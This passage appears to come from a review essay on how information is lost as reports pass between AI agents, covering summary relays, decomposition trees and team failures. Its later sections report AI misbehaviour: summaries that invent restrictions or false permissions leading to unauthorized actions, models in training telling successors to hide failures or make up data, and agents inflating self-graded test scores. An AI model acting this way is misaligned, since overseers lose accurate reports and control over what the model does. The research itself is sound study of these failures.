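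In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize passages of a book, then summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. A person could judge each step without reading the book. For about 5 percent of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a human. Later researchers examined whether such summaries were faithful to the book and, according to Peters and Chin-Yee, found Claude models more faithful than GPT models.

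### Eight lives and a 300-character note

When the last summary in a chain is poor, the cause could be that each summary was too short or that each writer had only the previous summary to work from. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these causes in an experiment with chains of agents.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how the agent must set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has first made one further move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent sees lamps change and games end, and has to work out why. Each attempt, called a life, is scored from 0 to 5. The rules stay the same from one life to the next, but each life begins in a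 different situation, so memorizing a sequence of button presses doesn't help.

The rules of every world fit into a 300-character note. Given such a note, the model Liu used to check the worlds reached the goal in 95.8 percent of lives, compared with 0.6 percent without one. The rules are therefore short enough to write down and easy enough to follow, so if a chain of agents does badly, there must be another cause.

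Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row.

| Arrangement | Who plays | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One agent | Its own full history | (no note) |
| Record relay | A new agent each life | The full record of earlier lives | (no note) |
| Compaction relay | A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The full record of all lives so far |
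| Relay | A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |

Each arrangement differs from the one above it in one respect. Moving from the first to the second changes the agent, moving to the third compresses the record once, and moving to the fourth means that every note after the first condenses an earlier note. If M, F, C and R are the average scores in the four arrangements, in that order, the total loss splits into three parts:

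```
M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)
```

All six models did worse in the relay than with memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.21 when it knew nothing about a world. Over the last four of the eight lives, it averaged 4.57 with memory and 4.12 in the relay, so about 19 percent of its gain from history was lost in the notes. The other models lost between 26 and 48 percent. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a lone agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it did slightly worse.

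Liu then ran all four arrangements with three of the models, each on the ten worlds where it had lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24 with memory, 4.29 in the record relay, 3.47 in the compaction relay and 1.65 in the ordinary relay. Changing the agent therefore did not lower the score, compressing once lowered it by 0.82, and compressing repeatedly lowered it by a further 1.82, or 70 percent of the total loss. Repeated compression accounted for 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because Terra also wrote poor notes when it had the full record.

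Picking the worlds with the largest losses can exaggerate the benefit of reading the record, since in some of them the relay will have done badly only by chance. But Liu also ran the compaction relay with Sol on all 56 worlds, and it recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61 percent. The finding doesn't depend on the choice of worlds, though the headline figure is somewhat high.

### What was missing from the notes

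The chains usually kept rules that were already written down but rarely added missing ones. If one of Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89 percent of cases. This is close to the 90 percent assumed for each writer in the 64-leaf tree, although a rule of the game is more obviously worth keeping than a remark about sampling dates. A rule absent from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time.

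Liu attributes the loss to agents writing down only what they have already worked out. Some rules take several lives to work out. Until then, the evidence is a set of odd events that no single agent can interpret, and each agent leaves them out of its note because it doesn't know they matter. The relay lost 0.03 marks in worlds that Sol could solve by itself within two lives, and 1.01 marks in worlds that it solved after the fourth life or never.

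As in the example of the pumps and the dry summer, the evidence is divided, but between lives instead of leaves. This division also explains why better instructions didn't help. Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request for a note, 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when asked to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Lengthening the ordinary notes to 1,500 characters raised Sol's score to 3.83, apparently because they had room for observations that nobody had explained yet. Doubling the length again brought no further gain.

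The chains of human players described earlier did about as well as people who played alone. Those players faced the same games each time, and one person could often discover a useful rule in two lives, so this result doesn't show that people write better notes than models.

Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This is easy when the record is eight short games. In a decomposition tree, a node high up would have to read everything below it, which the tree is supposed to make unnecessary. Liu's worlds are also artificial, and he doesn't claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

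### Pointers that nobody follows

Attaching a pointer to the record is a less resource-intensive way to keep it available. Many systems already save a tool's long output to a file and give the agent the file's location. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents open the file. Each report went up only one step, from a tool to the agent using it, without another agent summarizing it.

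The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. PHREEQC writes a report of each simulation, and an agent can also have it write selected results to a second file. When the researchers gave the agents an index to the report instead of its text, three GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

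The GPT models usually read the second file instead. It contained the same results with more digits, and the models often cut off the extra digits rather than rounding. In one run, the report gave an acidity of pH 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

The index lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9, compared with pasting the report into the conversation. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models showed no measurable loss of accuracy. To check that the way the report was delivered caused the difference, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point with each method. It answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly with the pasted report and 61.8 percent with the index.

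Accuracy fell partly because the answer options often differed only in the last digit. The failure to open the report is a more general problem, but the agents almost always opened it when instructed to answer from it. If they then saw the right value, they answered correctly about 99 percent of the time. An instruction to round correctly had no effect.

A person giving such an instruction has to know which file matters. That is obvious with one simulation and one report, but not at the top of a tree with 64 pointers.

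### How much reaches the top of a tree

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) calculates how many of the findings made by the leaves of a tree of agents reach the top. It estimates how much an agent carries forward at one step, using existing logs rather than running a tree, and puts that estimate into a formula much like Downs's.

```
findings that reach the top = C^k × N^(1 − δ)
```

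N is the number of findings at the bottom, and k is the number of layers that summarize them. C is the chance that a finding survives one summary when it is the only finding a node receives, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the node receives more. He estimates C at 0.571 and δ at 0.34.

Under the formula, about nine of 64 findings reach the top if one agent reads them all, and about three if they pass through three layers of nodes that each read four reports. Having each node read fewer reports doesn't help, because the total loss from crowding is the same however the tree is arranged, and each added layer loses another 43 percent of the remaining findings.

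The estimate of C comes from 550 occasions when an agent searched the web and got exactly one result. In 57 percent of them, the agent's next message mentioned the result. But a page of search results is not much like a report from another agent. And an agent loses nothing by ignoring a useless page, as He acknowledges, so the estimate, like Downs's one half, shows how much material disappears, not whether it would have mattered to those at the top.

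He also gives reasons for having layers. An error that enters the top node's working text stays there for the rest of the task, and a node that reads fewer items takes in fewer errors. Dividing the work can also cost less once there are several hundred findings. He weighs errors against lost findings and concludes that two or three layers are best for tasks of the sizes he found in practice.

Experiments with teams of agents have mostly used a single layer of reporting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In a "centralized" team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In an "independent" team, the members work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.

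| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | at least 55% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. The Minecraft tasks consist of a few steps that depend on one another. A centralized team would assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the object, though one agent could do all this in three moves. This supports Wentworth's point that the difficulty is finding a good way to divide the work.

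Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total number of steps as the lone agent, so each member had fewer steps and some may have run out. The results therefore don't show that the teams failed because information was lost between agents. The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent.

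A coordinator that checks answers seems to be worth having. On a test of finding information across many web pages, independent teams did 35 percent worse than a single agent, while centralized teams did about as well as the single agent. The coordinator could detect when two answers conflicted, which a program that only joins answers can't do.

### Where teams of agents go wrong

Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted failures by type in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their classification covers 1,642 logs from seven systems and divides failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Reports in these systems went in several directions, depending on the design.

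Some of the types resemble problems Wilensky described. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes one as failing to share critical data with other agents and another as disregarding what other agents contribute. Cemri and colleagues also made the comparison with human organizations, writing in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed, and that better models alone will not be enough.

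He counted how often each group appears in the logs. Agents worked at cross purposes in 53 percent of them, and 75 percent contained at least one failure, though a log with a failure may still end in a correct answer. Some types of failure also depend on how the systems were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents don't lose the conversation history, for example, when each keeps its own working text, as the nodes of a decomposition tree do.

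A case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks much like uncertainty absorption. Several agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, each building on the previous one's work. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case from the same paper, agents criticized one another's forecasts, and the one that was right adopted the majority's view. These are single cases, chosen to illustrate a type of failure.

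### Instructions on the way down

A node can answer only the question it receives, so a tree can also lose information as questions pass down it. Using logs that Cemri and colleagues collected, He estimates that about one instruction in sixteen leads the receiving agent away from the intended task. Nearly all the evidence for that estimate comes from one of the seven systems.

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build software agents for businesses, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. One model planned the work and wrote instructions for a helper, which saw only those instructions and wrote the code. In about 10 percent of attempts, the instructions omitted the exact names of the data fields the finished program had to use. Wrong field names can make a program fail completely even if everything else is right. The strongest models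 did not leave the names out.

The planning model also had to question a simulated customer who gave details only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, obtained 65 percent of the requirements. In the earlier experiments, where asking looked easy, the agent already knew exactly what it needed from the other agent, an error code.

### Rules that nobody made

Summaries can also contain things that were never in the record. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its working text. Many systems then have it write a summary, delete most of the rest and continue from the summary. Wenhui Chu's *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines whether these summaries state permissions or prohibitions that don't exist. The report is passed on only once, from an agent to its successor, which is usually the same model.

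The agents did invented office tasks, such as publishing a document or correcting customer records, and a hidden list specified which actions needed approval. On new tasks, 1.2 percent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 percent by gpt-oss-20b stated a restriction that didn't exist. False permissions appeared in 0.1 percent of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3 percent of gpt-oss-20b's. The true rates may be higher, because Chu examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Two copies of Claude made the final judgments, and two people who checked a sample agreed only moderately with those judgments.

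False permissions were rare but sometimes led to unauthorized actions. In one task, someone approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. Chu reran successors from the same point with the false sentences replaced by harmless filler. Over two sets of tasks, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and successors that could read the full history took none. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and every case that improved came from gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, unauthorized actions fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could be chance.

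Removing the false restrictions had less effect. In Chu's preplanned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the false sentences replaced, a difference that chance could easily explain. A follow-up found a somewhat larger effect that depended on a few tasks. Most of these restrictions had appeared after the agent asked to do something to the wrong document and the system refused. Without the false rule, the successor still didn't know which document was the right one, so it kept asking.

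Many of the false restrictions seem to have started with a vague sentence in the agents' general instructions: "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the request, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new tasks. The agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

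### Agents that misreport their own work

None of this suggests the agents gained from their mistakes. The behavior most like shading appears in OpenAI's reports on models in training, which Chu describes. During reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, some models wrote summaries telling their successors to hide failures or to make up missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's. It says better grading lowered the rate in later training.

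Unlike the models in the experiments above, these were trained with reward. The figures still can't show whether reward causes shading, because they don't include the same models before training. Reward for finishing a task also differs from the approval of the node above. A model may learn to conceal a failure because concealment led to a higher score, even if nobody rated its summaries. Chu also mentions research in which a coding agent instructed to cause harm could put false facts into its summaries because nobody was monitoring them.

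An agent can also give its superior an overly favorable picture without concealing anything. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, the models wrote their own tests for the software they were building and tried to raise their scores. In 13 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, the self-graded score rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the score on independent tests the model had not seen rose by 3.2 points.

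The tests that models wrote for themselves were often too easy. Across all models, 65 percent of attempts reached a nearly perfect score, and half the test sets had at most seven or eight examples. A customer who saw only the self-graded score would have been misled, as by a plant manager who picks his own targets. But the model used the same score to choose which version of its work to keep, so it was misled too, which makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely.

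### What the experiments leave untested

The studies differ in how far a report traveled and in how real the work was.

| Study | Direction of the report | Steps in a row | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Up to a reader | 1 | Published research |
| Liu | Along a chain | 7 | Invented worlds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up from a tool | 1 | Chemistry questions |
| He | Up a tree, by calculation | 1 measured | Logs of web research |
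| Kim and colleagues | Up to a coordinator | 1 | Standard test tasks |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Down to a helper | 1 | Simulated businesses |
| Chu | Along a chain | 1 | Invented office tasks |

Only Liu followed reports through more than one step, and the agents passed them along a line, so no agent had to combine reports from several sources. Deep trees of agents may be hard to study partly because few people use them. In a study by He of 7,244 logged sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the agent handed work to a helper in 7.8 percent of sessions, and no helper handed work to another helper.

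None of these experiments compared the reports of a model rewarded for pleasing its reader with those of an unrewarded copy, and none planted a caveat in one leaf's record and tracked it up through several layers. Liu's worlds could be adapted for both. Each node could receive the record of a few lives. Every world has a complete list of rules, so a researcher could check at each layer which rules had been lost.
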